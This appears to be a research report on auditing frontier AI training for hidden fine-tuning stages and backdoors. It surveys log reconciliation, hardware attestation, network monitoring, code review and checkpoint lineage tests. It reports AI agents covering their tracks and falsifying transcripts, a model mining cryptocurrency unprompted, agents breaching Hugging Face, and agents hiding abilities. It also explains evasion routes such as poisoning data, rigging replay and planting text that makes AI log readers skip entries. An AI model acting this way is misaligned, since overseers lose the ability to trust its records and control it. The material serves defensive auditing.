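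Requiring several people to approve a change can help with truth as well as integrity, because the second person may notice that a record is wrong. Banerjee and Aarne want this requirement for changing datasets and data filters and for deploying a model. For each deployment, they want a log of who approved it, how the model was tested and how it should behave. The approvers have to examine what they sign and be independent of each other. Two engineers who report to the same executive would be a poor check on that executive, even if they were a good check on a rogue colleague, so an audit aimed at the leadership would need at least one approver from outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their measures slow down work enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

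### Hardware attestation

A log is harder to falsify if the people running the job don't write its entries. Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a protected key. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets an outsider check which program started on the machine.

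*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that applies this to the stages of a training pipeline. A monitoring program hashes every dataset and model that enters a stage, and the stage's code runs inside the protected environment. When the stage ends, the program hashes the outputs and signs a record of the operation with a key from that environment. Each record includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so the records form a chain from the original data to the finished model. They go into a Merkle tree that allows additions but no changes. A verifier checks the signatures, compares the hashes with expected values and follows the chain back as far as necessary.

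The prototype added less than 8% to training time in two case studies, both of which involved fine-tuning models far smaller than a frontier system. The main technical gap is that the protected environment covered the central processor but not the GPUs, which do most of the computation. Spoczynski and colleagues describe support for attesting GPUs as a remaining difficulty.

Atlas's security assumptions matter even more for a suspicious auditor. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, that the log's operators are honest and that participants manage their keys properly. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which is reasonable when a customer worries about a remote intruder or a dishonest employee of a cloud company. But a developer that owns its data centre has unlimited physical access to its own chips. Somebody also has to supply the expected values that attestations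 are checked against. If the approved training program contains a concealed instruction, the processor will still attest that the approved program ran. Atlas can record only pipelines that run with its monitoring program attached, so a job on a machine without that program produces no attestation.

A company can make such a job harder to exploit by refusing to use models that arrive without records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model must pass before the company trains it further or puts it into service. Each model comes with signed claims about the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware, tied to the hash of its exact weights. The gate checks the signatures and scans for malicious code, then admits the model, blocks it or holds it for review. An altered copy has a different hash, so the original's signed claims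 can't be reused for it.

This would work well when the model is transferred into service. But the signature ties a claim to a file without showing that the claim is true, so a dishonest developer could sign a plausible but false history for the altered copy. Tan and colleagues wrote a position paper with no experimental results, and they accept that such checks can't rule out subtle backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates).

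### AI agents as a threat to the log

Some AI agents have tried to cover their tracks, according to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reported in 2026. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, METR's Rein (2026) warns that such evidence helps only as long as the agents can't interfere with it, and argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display what agents do as security-critical infrastructure.

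An AI agent that writes training code or launches jobs should not have permission to edit the training logs or switch them off. A separate service should write the logs, whether the concern is tampering by an AI agent or by a human engineer.

Rein also advises treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input. This is especially important when an auditor uses a language model to read millions of log entries, because an agent could put text in a job's name or error message that causes the language model to skip the entry. Hashing would not help, because the text would have been in the entry from the start.

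## Matching jobs, data reads and saved weights to the declared runs

Once a developer has sealed its logs, the auditor can compare them with the declaration one event at a time. Accountants call this reconciliation. They pair up the entries in two records of the same events, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and investigate any left unmatched.

The auditor has to match declared runs and records in both directions. Each declared run should have at least one scheduler job, a version of the code, a set of data reads, a starting checkpoint, a saved result and an approval. A declared run with no job may have happened outside the audit boundary or not at all. In the other direction, every job, data read and saved checkpoint should belong to a declared run or have some other explanation. This second check is the one that could expose undeclared fine-tuning, because it tests whether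 the declaration is complete.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer declares three runs: supervised fine-tuning (run A), preference tuning (run B) and reinforcement learning (run C). It released the weights from run C. The cluster's records for the same period contain five jobs.

| Job | GPU-hours | Weights read | Data read | Weights written | Declared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | Pretrained model | Example conversations | Partial checkpoint, before a crash | A |
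| 2 | 4,000 | Partial checkpoint from job 1 | Example conversations | A-final | A |
| 3 | 1,500 | A-final | Pairs of answers | B-final | B |
| 4 | 20,000 | B-final | Maths and coding tasks | C-final (released) | C |
| 5 | 96 | C-final | One 30-megabyte file | X | None |

Run A took two jobs because the first one crashed, so the auditor can't just compare the number of jobs with the number of runs. Jobs 1 to 4 each used a code version that the declaration names, and each has an approval on file. Job 5 used the same code version as run A, but nobody approved the job. It read the released weights and a file that the declaration doesn't mention, and it wrote new weights.

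The auditor should match files by their hashes, because a file can keep its name while its contents change. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If somebody slipped 250 documents into the example conversations, no row of the table would change, and only comparing the file's hash with that of the approved dataset would reveal the addition.

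Stored files need an explanation, just as jobs do. If no job in the log wrote a file, somebody probably brought the file in from outside or deleted the record of the job that wrote it.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

Most unmatched jobs at a real company will be harmless. Job 5 could have been an evaluation, a format conversion, a failed run or an abandoned experiment, and the auditor needs different records to rule out each one.

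An evaluation reads a model and a set of test questions, then writes scores. It doesn't need to write new weights, and the storage log shows that job 5 did, so the auditor can rule out this explanation. The auditor has to check what kind of file the job wrote, not just its size, because some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of changes, often less than 1% of the size of the full weights.

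A format conversion also writes new weights. For example, engineers might store each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves the file's size. But a conversion needs little or no training data and usually finishes quickly. If the developer says that job 5 was a conversion, the auditor can repeat it on C-final and compare the hash of the result with the hash of X.

If a run failed, the scheduler should have recorded an error, and the job's metrics should stop early. Even then, the auditor can't dismiss the run without knowing whether anyone later read its saved weights. Job 1 crashed and left a checkpoint that the developer went on to use, and a saboteur could stop a job as soon as it had saved what they wanted.

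An abandoned experiment is the hardest to rule out, because it is a real fine-tuning run and its job records could look exactly like those of sabotage. The auditor can tell the two apart by checking what happened to X afterwards. If the storage log is complete and shows that nobody opened or copied X before it was deleted, X can't have affected the released model. If a serving machine loaded X the next day, the developer's explanation is false. The auditor should also look for jobs that used X to generate text, since another model could have been trained on that text.

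If none of these explanations holds, job 5 was an undeclared fine-tuning run, and somebody used the result. The auditor still doesn't know the run's purpose, but now knows which account submitted it and which file to read. A dishonest developer would leave that file out of a declaration.

### Small runs, and logs under one person's control

Job 5 used 96 of the cluster's 30,796 GPU-hours, or about 0.3%. If the auditor could measure the total only to within 5%, the margin of error would be about 1,540 GPU-hours, sixteen times the size of the job. Matching avoids this problem because the auditor looks for an entry with no match, and an entry for 96 GPU-hours is as easy to find as one for 20,000. Matching works only if the job left an entry somewhere.

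An employee acting alone would struggle to prevent that, because the entries are spread across the scheduler's log, the storage log and the network records.

Leaders who control all three could delete the entries. They could also keep the entries, add a plausible experiment and a matching approval to account for them, and replace the original data with a harmless file. Logs controlled by one party can match and still be false, so ten matching logs from one department are weaker evidence than two from organisations with no reason to protect each other.

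### Firewall and storage records

In one case, a partly independent record exposed activity that the training team had not noticed. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained ROME, a model that carries out tasks by running code and using software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. It then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system measurements and training records, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The model had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted GPUs to mining without being told to do either.

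The firewall helped because it did not depend on the training software. The mining took place inside approved training jobs, so a check that only matched jobs to declared runs would not have detected it. But a firewall could fail to detect a hidden fine-tuning stage in an approved job, because fine-tuning, unlike mining, does not require communication with the outside world.

Storage access logs are more useful against hidden fine-tuning, since the job has to get its starting weights and data from somewhere and save the result. They are partly independent if a separate team or an outside company runs the storage. Even a storage log that no one has falsified has gaps. A machine that has already copied the weights to its own disk can use them again without creating a new entry. Many jobs may share one account, which hides who was responsible. Serving machines read the released weights all the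 time, so a single read of C-final is weak evidence of fine-tuning. Job 5 is suspicious because it read released weights and unlisted data, then wrote new weights.

### Traffic between chips

When a training job spans several machines, the chips have to exchange data constantly. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, each group of chips processes a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of every step. Network switches can record how much data each machine sent to each of the others, and when, without cooperation from the people running the job.

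*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to diagnose slow training jobs on a platform whose operator can't see its customers' settings. It groups any two GPUs that exchange data and joins groups that overlap. It then merges groups that occupy the same set of machines, because the switches don't record traffic between GPUs inside one machine. From one minute of records covering 2,880 GPUs, it identified 19 training jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the internal teams that used the cluster. On a 1,024-GPU job, it reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3% of the job's own logs.

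An auditor could use this method to count jobs without relying on the scheduler, and to count the steps in each. If the developer declared 2,000 updates and the traffic showed 2,300, the developer would need to explain the other 300. The traffic could also help test a claim that a job was only an evaluation, since an ordinary evaluation has no gradients to combine.

However, the method would probably miss job 5, because one machine with eight GPUs could do the work in 12 hours and none of the traffic between those GPUs would reach a switch. It might also miss a secret job that ran on exactly the same machines as a declared one, if the system merged their groups. Jiang and colleagues were not trying to catch anyone, so their results don't show how well the method works against people who disguise their traffic.

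*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways such disguise could succeed. An operator can split a large workload into small ones that look innocuous. The traffic inside a server may also look the same for training and ordinary use of a model, because both benefit from spreading the work over several chips.

Some researchers want to capture the data itself as well as record its size and timing. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept what the chips send each other. A trusted computer would then check the intercepted data against the declared work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also suggests monitoring this traffic, with power measurements as a cross-check. Developers could add some taps to existing machines, but the strongest versions need new hardware next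 to the chips.

The taps would be only part of the system. When Baker and colleagues listed the open problems in July 2025, researchers still had to design the taps or find suitable ones, build small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure, and establish a way to prove from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the claimed workload. The last problem matters most for completeness, which requires showing that nothing else ran on the same chips. This is harder than confirming that a declared job took place.

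The boundary devices that Cankaya and colleagues designed avoid some of these difficulties by recording only what enters and leaves a data centre. But they would miss an altered model that the developer trains and deploys in the same building, because only its answers to users need to leave.

Even the answers could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape detection, because chips don't always produce identical results when an auditor repeats a calculation. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out Olmo 3 32B's 64 gigabytes of weights in about three and a half hours. This is a worst case, and exactly repeatable calculations could remove most of the hidden capacity. The team has not yet tested the complete device, and leaves taps between chips to later work.

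### Reading millions of records

Matching is a lot of work at a large developer, and automation is adding to it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems doing research can produce more experiments, code and decisions than people can easily review. They also note that these systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work done by humans.

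Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 1, 2027 for moving toward what it calls "eyes on everything". The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to check them for signs of concerning behaviour by people or other AI systems, partly to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. Central records would make it much easier to match jobs, data reads and saved weights to the declared runs. They would also put more of the evidence under the same administrators, so an auditor who suspects the leadership would want copies from the original systems too.

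Database queries can do much of the matching without AI. For example, a query can pair a job with a declared run if the records of both contain the same checkpoint hash. AI is more useful for the records the queries can't match, where the explanation may be in a job's name, a comment in the code or a conversation between engineers.

The order matters because AI readers raise false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on logs of AI agents that human reviewers had already labelled. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent logs, the best models caught nearly all attempts to cheat on a task's scoring and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Catching the rest would have meant many more false alarms. Two other models refused to read the logs.

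Suppose a developer ran 100,000 jobs in a year, one of which was an undeclared fine-tuning run. An AI reader with the same error rate would wrongly flag about 5,000 jobs. If a database query had already accounted for all but 200 jobs, the AI would need to read only those, and would wrongly flag about ten. The error rate for training jobs could be quite different, since Hall and Thompson tested other kinds of misbehaviour.

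METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best precedent for a log review on this scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. The investigation was not a training audit, and its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

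The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Semafor compared the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. They used about $400,000 of computing credit to have AI agents read the material, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. The material covered roughly one week of activity, while a training history can cover months or years.

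The AI readers were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for three people to check. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which a general search for deception missed. The researchers found this only in follow-up analysis, then searched specifically for tampering.

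The review depended heavily on OpenAI, the company under investigation, which supplied the records, the credit and the model that read the records, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The researchers found no sign that the model had deliberately misreported what it read, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. An auditor investigating a developer's leadership would need to use a model that the developer did not supply.

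The transcripts also did not give the time of each action, so the researchers estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In their tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. An auditor who matches jobs to file transfers by time would face the same problem if the systems' clocks disagreed or if some entries had no time.

For a training audit, the most useful part of the review was a test of whether the records were complete. The researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, the researchers could trace only three to that set. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant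 activity. It then provided a much larger set, and the researchers used it to find the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more.

An auditor could test a developer's records in the same way, by drawing saved checkpoints at random and tracing each to the job that wrote it. This would quickly show whether the developer had withheld a large part of its logs, but it could easily miss a single undeclared run. Even if the auditor traced all 100 checkpoints in a sample, up to about 3% of the rest could still have no matching job, or 300 out of 10,000, so the auditor has to match every checkpoint to find one such run.

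## Reading training code and configuration for undeclared stages

An auditor can match every job to a declared run and still miss an undeclared stage that ran inside one of those jobs. To find it, the auditor has to read the job's code and configuration. The code defines what the training program can do, such as load data, compute the loss and update the weights. The configuration, usually a text file, selects what the program does in a particular run. In the earlier five-job example, job 5 used the same code version as run A, so an auditor who compared only code versions would have found no difference. The configuration would have shown the different starting weights and the unlisted data file.

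### Where an undeclared stage could appear

| Part of the pipeline | What an undeclared addition might look like | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset list and mixing weights | An extra file path, perhaps with a tiny weight | The dataset inventory, with hashes and token counts |
| Filters | An exception that lets one source skip a check | The filtering policy and the log of changes to the data |
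| Stage order | One more call to the training routine, before or after a declared stage | The list of declared runs |
| Starting checkpoint | A path to something other than the previous stage's result | The checkpoint lineage |
| Loss or reward | An additional term or a second grader | The written training objective and the graders' instructions |
| Adapters | A small file of weight changes, loaded at the start or added at the end | The list of components in the released model |
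| Merging | An additional model in the average | The merge recipe, with the hash and proportion of each model |

Adapters and merging deserve particular attention because both can change a model's weights without any training in the job that applies them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model fixed. In LoRA, a widely used type, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

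new weights = original weights + scale × B × A

If the original matrix is 5,000 by 5,000 and the thin matrices have a width of 16, B and A together hold 160,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in the original. Once the developer adds the product of B and A to the original weights, the model is its usual size and no longer needs a separate adapter file. The training may have happened elsewhere, and the only sign of it in this job could be one line of code that loads the file and adds it.

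Merging is easier to check. If the developer declares that a model is the plain average of two others, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, the auditor can average those two checkpoints and compare the result with the model. A third model that contributed 10% would shift nearly every weight.

Rewards can be harder to read than losses. In reinforcement learning, the reward may be the sum of several scores, some of which may come from a language model acting as a judge. The code then shows only that a judge exists and how much its score counts. The judge's written instructions specify what it rewards, so the auditor needs those too. The accidental grading of chains of thought at OpenAI happened in this part of the pipeline.

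Banerjee and Aarne worry that an attacker could replace a filter with a less accurate one or sabotage its development. They suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch. An auditor could run the developer's filter on such samples without reading its code. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to log every change to a dataset and to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic text. The second record would help an auditor notice that a declared dataset came from an undeclared model.

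### A data source that rounds to zero

Pretraining programs usually draw text from many sources, and each source's mixing weight sets its share of the tokens. Suppose a developer trains on one trillion tokens from four sources but publishes a table with only the first three weights, rounded to one decimal place.

| Source | Actual weight | Rounded weight | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 75.99% | 76.0% | 759.9 billion |
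| Code | 16.00% | 16.0% | 160 billion |
| Academic papers | 8.00% | 8.0% | 80 billion |
| Undeclared source | 0.01% | 0.0% | 100 million |

The three published figures are correctly rounded and add up to 100.0%. The fourth source would have appeared as 0.0% even if the developer had listed it, because any weight below 0.05%, or 500 million tokens, rounds to zero.

The undeclared source's hundred million tokens could be more than enough to install a backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the 250 documents that were enough in the experiment described earlier averaged 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in all. The undeclared source is roughly 350 times larger. A loyalty may be harder to install this way than a simple backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data can produce a sophisticated loyalty.

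More decimal places would help only so far, since 287,000 tokens is about 0.00003% of the run. The auditor should instead ask for every file's hash and the number of tokens the program drew from it. A file's size alone isn't enough, because the program may read a small file many times:

number of passes = mixing weight × total tokens ÷ tokens in the file

If the undeclared source is a file of one million tokens, the program read it 100 times. A developer might have good reasons to repeat a small, high-quality dataset, but that many passes over one file would justify asking the developer why.

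### Repository code and the code that ran

The repository stores the code that engineers wrote and approved. The program that ran can differ from it in several ways, many of which are routine.

An engineer can override a setting by typing a new value on the command line when starting the job. Other settings have no fixed value until the program runs, such as a dataset described as "latest". The values the program finally uses make up the resolved configuration. Suppose a developer declares 2,000 updates on version 3 of a set of conversations:

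| Setting | In the repository | On the command line | Resolved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Pretrained model | No change | Pretrained model |
| Updates | 2,000 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Dataset | Conversations, latest version | No change | Conversations, version 4 |

The repository is consistent with the declaration on every line. Only the resolved configuration shows the extra 300 updates and the different data.

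Differences also come from outside libraries, which handle much of a training program's work, including optimisation. If the job loads a different or privately altered version of a library, the training changes without any change to the developer's own repository.

The best-known example of this gap comes from ordinary software. In 2024 an attacker put a backdoor into xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the attacker made honest contributions for years and then hid encoded data among the project's test files. The script that activated the data was only in the packaged release, so someone who read the whole repository would have seen some odd test files but not the script. An engineer discovered the backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins.

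Manual operations may leave no code to read. An engineer can open a checkpoint in an interactive session, average it with another or change some values, and save the result under the old name. The auditor would have to notice that the next stage's starting weights have a different hash from the previous stage's final weights.

### Binding the code to each job

A developer can narrow the gap by recording exactly what each job ran. When a job starts, the system that launches it should save the job's number with the hash of the code version, the hash of the container image (a package containing the program and the libraries it needs), and the resolved configuration. When the job ends, the system should add the hashes of the weights the job saved.

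Tan and colleagues give a fuller list of what to bind to a run that includes dataset versions and sampling rules, exact library versions, random seeds, chip type and driver software, start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. With such a record, the auditor can compare the resolved configuration directly with the declaration. The auditor can also rebuild the container image from the approved code and check whether the hashes match, provided the build process gives identical results each time. A check like this would probably have exposed the extra script in xz Utils.

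The record still has to come from somewhere the training script can't edit. Many teams already use experiment trackers, which display each run's settings and metrics, but Spoczynski and colleagues point out that these typically provide only unauthenticated metadata. A tracker is therefore useful for finding runs to investigate but is weak evidence of what those runs did. The container hash identifies only the package that started, and the program inside could download more code afterward, so the developer would need to block such downloads or record them.

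Manual edits need a different rule, because there may be no job to bind anything to. Spoczynski and colleagues require every transformation of a model to produce an authenticated record. The gate that Tan and colleagues propose could then reject a hand-edited checkpoint that lacks this record.

Binding the training record to a specification is most useful when someone other than the party being checked wrote the specification. In the outsourced training that Xia and colleagues study, the client supplies the data and agrees the starting weights, adapter settings and other training settings in advance. The record of every step includes a fingerprint of that specification, so a departure from it counts as a violation. A developer under audit, by contrast, writes both the specification and the program. The hashes can show that the developer ran the program it submitted, but someone still has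 to read the program to learn whether it does what the declaration describes.

### Why a successful replay is not enough

Auditors still need to read the training code and configuration even if they can use replay, which means running a stretch of training again from a saved state. In a replay, the declared step appears to be true if the program turns the starting weights into the recorded final weights. Baker and colleagues describe how a dishonest "training" program could pass this test by overwriting the weights with values computed beforehand and stored in the data.

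Take a single weight that starts at 0.80, with a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1. Ordinary training with the simplest update rule gives

0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75

The rigged program ignores the gradient, reads 0.62 from a file and saves that value. An auditor who reruns it will get 0.62 every time, so the replay will match the record even if the value came from an undeclared fine-tuning run on another machine.

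Baker and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, separate two requirements. Running the declared program must produce the declared result, and it must be infeasible to construct such a declaration without having run the program. Replay tests only the first requirement. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) similarly concludes that even if a replay regenerates a reinforcement learning record exactly, this does not establish that the claimed training procedure produced the record.

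### Requiring code to look like training

One remedy that Baker and colleagues propose is to accept only code with the structure of gradient descent, the method behind nearly all large-model training. In slightly simplified form, each update must satisfy

*g*ᵢ = ∇L(*f*(*W*ᵢ, *X*ᵢ))

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights before the update, *X*ᵢ is the batch of data, *f* is the model and L is the loss. The gradient *g*ᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The update rule *u* turns the current and earlier gradients into a change in the weights. This form covers Adam and other common optimisers, including those used in reinforcement learning.

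The developer submits the model, loss, gradient calculation and update rule as separate functions. The auditor runs the program that connects them and isolates each function so that it can read only its permitted inputs. The auditor can also replace the developer's gradient calculation with a trusted one. The update rule must be short, for example under 10,000 characters of Python. The deceptive program from the previous example would fail because its update rule could no longer read the file containing 0.62.

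These restrictions leave the model and the loss function as the main places to hide something, so the auditor can concentrate on those. Baker and colleagues consider a hypothetical loss function that pulls the weights toward a model trained elsewhere. They think other checks might expose it, such as testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently processed. The structure does not cover merging, so the auditor would have to repeat any merge separately.

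Code written for speed may not divide neatly into these functions. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers may need to submit two versions, one arranged for inspection and one they say they ran, and that the auditor could check that the outputs are sufficiently similar. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves in certain ways, would give stronger assurance but could severely restrict how engineers write their programs and slow them down.

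The auditor can also check the data for stored weights, for example by comparing token frequencies with what is normal for text or code, measuring how well an existing model predicts the data, or tracing a random sample to a public dataset or an outside supplier. A full set of replacement weights for Olmo 3 32B would take up 64 gigabytes and should be hard to pass off as ordinary text, but an adapter would be far smaller. Tracing could also miss a message that somebody had planted in the public dataset. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for code and data designed to fool replay among the open problems.

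### How well reviewers find concealed changes

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) summarises an industry meeting where practitioners said that human review is the usual way to look for malicious code changes, but is error-prone. A change may look harmless alone and be malicious only in combination with others. One participant compared detecting malicious changes to the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve.

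AI code reviewers have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot often missed critical security flaws and commented mainly on minor issues like style and spelling. A year later, Yang and colleagues tested three newer AI reviewers on 1,088 flaws that other AI systems had deliberately hidden in widely used software. The reviewers each caught between 85% and 91% of the flaws, and only 28 got past all three.

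Reviewers missed more flaws when the flaws were part of a long history of changes. When the attacker worked only from a description of the task, the reviewers missed at most about 2% of flaws in single changes. They missed 5 to 14% when the attacker also had the project's real fix to imitate, and 17 to 24% when the flaw was in a sequence of 50 to 199 real changes. On the same 143 flaws, one reviewer caught 90% when it saw only the relevant changes and 80% when it saw the whole sequence. An auditor reading years of a developer's code would face the harder task of searching a long history. A reviewer from a second company caught about two thirds of the flaws that the Claude reviewers had missed, so adding one would cut a 14% miss rate to about 5%.

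These flaws all caused a program to crash, so running it could confirm them. Running code can also reveal hidden changes. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) tests Lily, a tool that uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching what it does. Lily detected backdoors in 90% of its runs on individual changes and 83% of its runs on complete releases. An undeclared training stage would not make the program crash, so neither set of results applies directly.

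The closest evidence on machine-learning code is less encouraging. *Research sabotage in ml codebases* describes an experiment in which reviewers examined nine research projects and versions of them altered to change the main result. Given a randomly chosen altered project and a randomly chosen honest one, the best AI reviewer would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, and people with AI assistance would do so 68% of the time. Each found the alteration in only about half of the altered projects. Bugs and odd choices in the honest projects caused many false alarms, and missing information was harder to spot than a coding error. The AI models in this test were older than those in Yang and colleagues' work, so current ones may do better.

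An auditor must also compare the code with a written declaration. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking 22 AI models to find mismatches between scientific papers and their code. The best models found 46.7% of 92 real mismatches. They did worst on steps that were in the code but missing from the paper, which is how an undeclared training stage would appear. Performance also fell as the papers and code became longer, and the median project had only about 39,000 tokens of code.

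A likely reason is that the models started from the paper and looked for each of its claims in the code. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used separate AI agents to check in both directions, some starting from the paper and others from the code to see whether the paper mentioned each important step. With the same underlying model, the share of mismatches found rose from 58.7% to 80.4%, and 93.7% of the reported mismatches were correct. Across four models, the gain was largest for steps missing from the papers being checked. An auditor should also work in both directions, and should list everything the code does to the weights before reading the declaration. But the mismatches in both studies came from ordinary research projects, and a developer who was hiding a stage would try to make it look routine.

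The auditor has an advantage over a general code reviewer because an undeclared stage has to get its data or altered weights from somewhere and change the model. The auditor can therefore start with the code that opens files, modifies weights or saves them. During a replay, the auditor can also log every file the program opens and compare the list with the dataset inventory. Baker and colleagues note that this is easier than proving a program free of backdoors on every possible input, because only its behaviour on the declared inputs matters. A stage that runs at a single step could still fall outside the stretches the auditor replays, so the auditor still has to read the code.

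A dishonest developer can also prepare for the audit. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test an automated reviewer many times with little effort. The auditor should therefore avoid announcing which models and instructions it will use. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely so that auditors can re-examine them years later with better methods. A developer would then have to hide an undeclared stage from future reviewers as well as current ones.

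## Testing whether each checkpoint follows from the one before

Code and configuration describe how a run should change the weights. The auditor can examine the checkpoints saved before and after the run to find out whether the weights changed that way.

### Lineage as a graph

The auditor can draw the checkpoints' lineage as a graph in which each point is a saved set of weights and each arrow is the operation that turned one set into another. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which presents a method for inferring models' lineage from their weights, uses a tree in which every model except the original has exactly one parent. An audit needs a graph that allows several parents, because some models are made by merging others.

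| Link | Shape | What the auditor must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | One parent, one child | The run started from the declared parent and used the declared data and settings, and nothing else changed the weights |
| Branch | One parent, several children | The same for every child, plus what happened to the children that the developer did not release |
| Merge | Several parents, one child | The declared parents, in the declared proportions, reproduce the child |
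| Adapter | A base model and a small file of changes, one child | The adapter came from a declared run on that base, and adding it reproduces the child |

The auditor can repeat merges and adapter additions in full, but training runs are much harder to check.

Even an open developer's published lineage can mislead. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the weights of the supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 2 1B and those of the main published version of its base model. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The result was 0.00, so the two models did not share their random starting weights. The fine-tuned model did match a checkpoint from the third of three midtraining runs, at 0.995. Altaf did not find out why the main version differs.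 Checkpoints from the other two midtraining runs scored 0.991, so a true parent scores only slightly higher than its siblings on this measure.

### Does the deployed model match its declared checkpoint?

The hash comparison recommended earlier, between the weights on the serving machines and the last declared checkpoint, takes the least effort of any test in the audit.

A hash mismatch may have a harmless cause. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that hashes stop matching after any change to the weights. If the developer converted the weights to a smaller number format before serving them, the auditor should repeat the conversion before comparing hashes. Hashing each weight matrix separately shows which parts of the model differ.

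The comparison has to cover everything the serving machines load, because an adapter that they apply while running leaves the main weights and their hash unchanged. The file on disk may also differ from what the chips hold in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that each chip could occasionally save a snapshot of its share of the weights, or a hash of it, ideally signed by the chip. Snapshots at unpredictable times would make it harder to load the declared model just for the inspection.

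An auditor with only chat access has no good substitute for this test. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied resellers that start a conversation with the model a customer pays for and then switch to a cheaper one. The replacement picks up the style of the earlier replies. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, a text classifier's score for detecting DeepSeek fell from 0.97 to 0.72. A secretly fine-tuned copy would probably resemble the original much more closely than DeepSeek resembles Claude.

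A matching hash does not test the checkpoint's earlier history. In the five-job example, the developer could declare X, the product of the unexplained fine-tuning job, as the result of run C. The hash would still match, because customers would receive exactly the declared checkpoint. Liu and Sharma require the first entry in the training record to start from the declared initial weights, and the deployed checkpoint to belong to the record. The auditor still has to test whether each checkpoint in the record follows from the one before.

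### Testing the links with weights and data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the approach that much of the later work builds on or tries to improve. The developer gives an auditor a training transcript, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints said to have produced the model. The auditor looks for signs that the transcript is false. The approach draws on Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method for showing that someone did the work of training a model they claim to own.

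One of their tests measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints:

size of change = ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖₂

The size of the change between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If a model had only two weights and they moved by 0.3 and 0.4, the size of the change would be 0.5. The size normally varies smoothly over a run, so the auditor should examine any stretch of training where it jumps suddenly.

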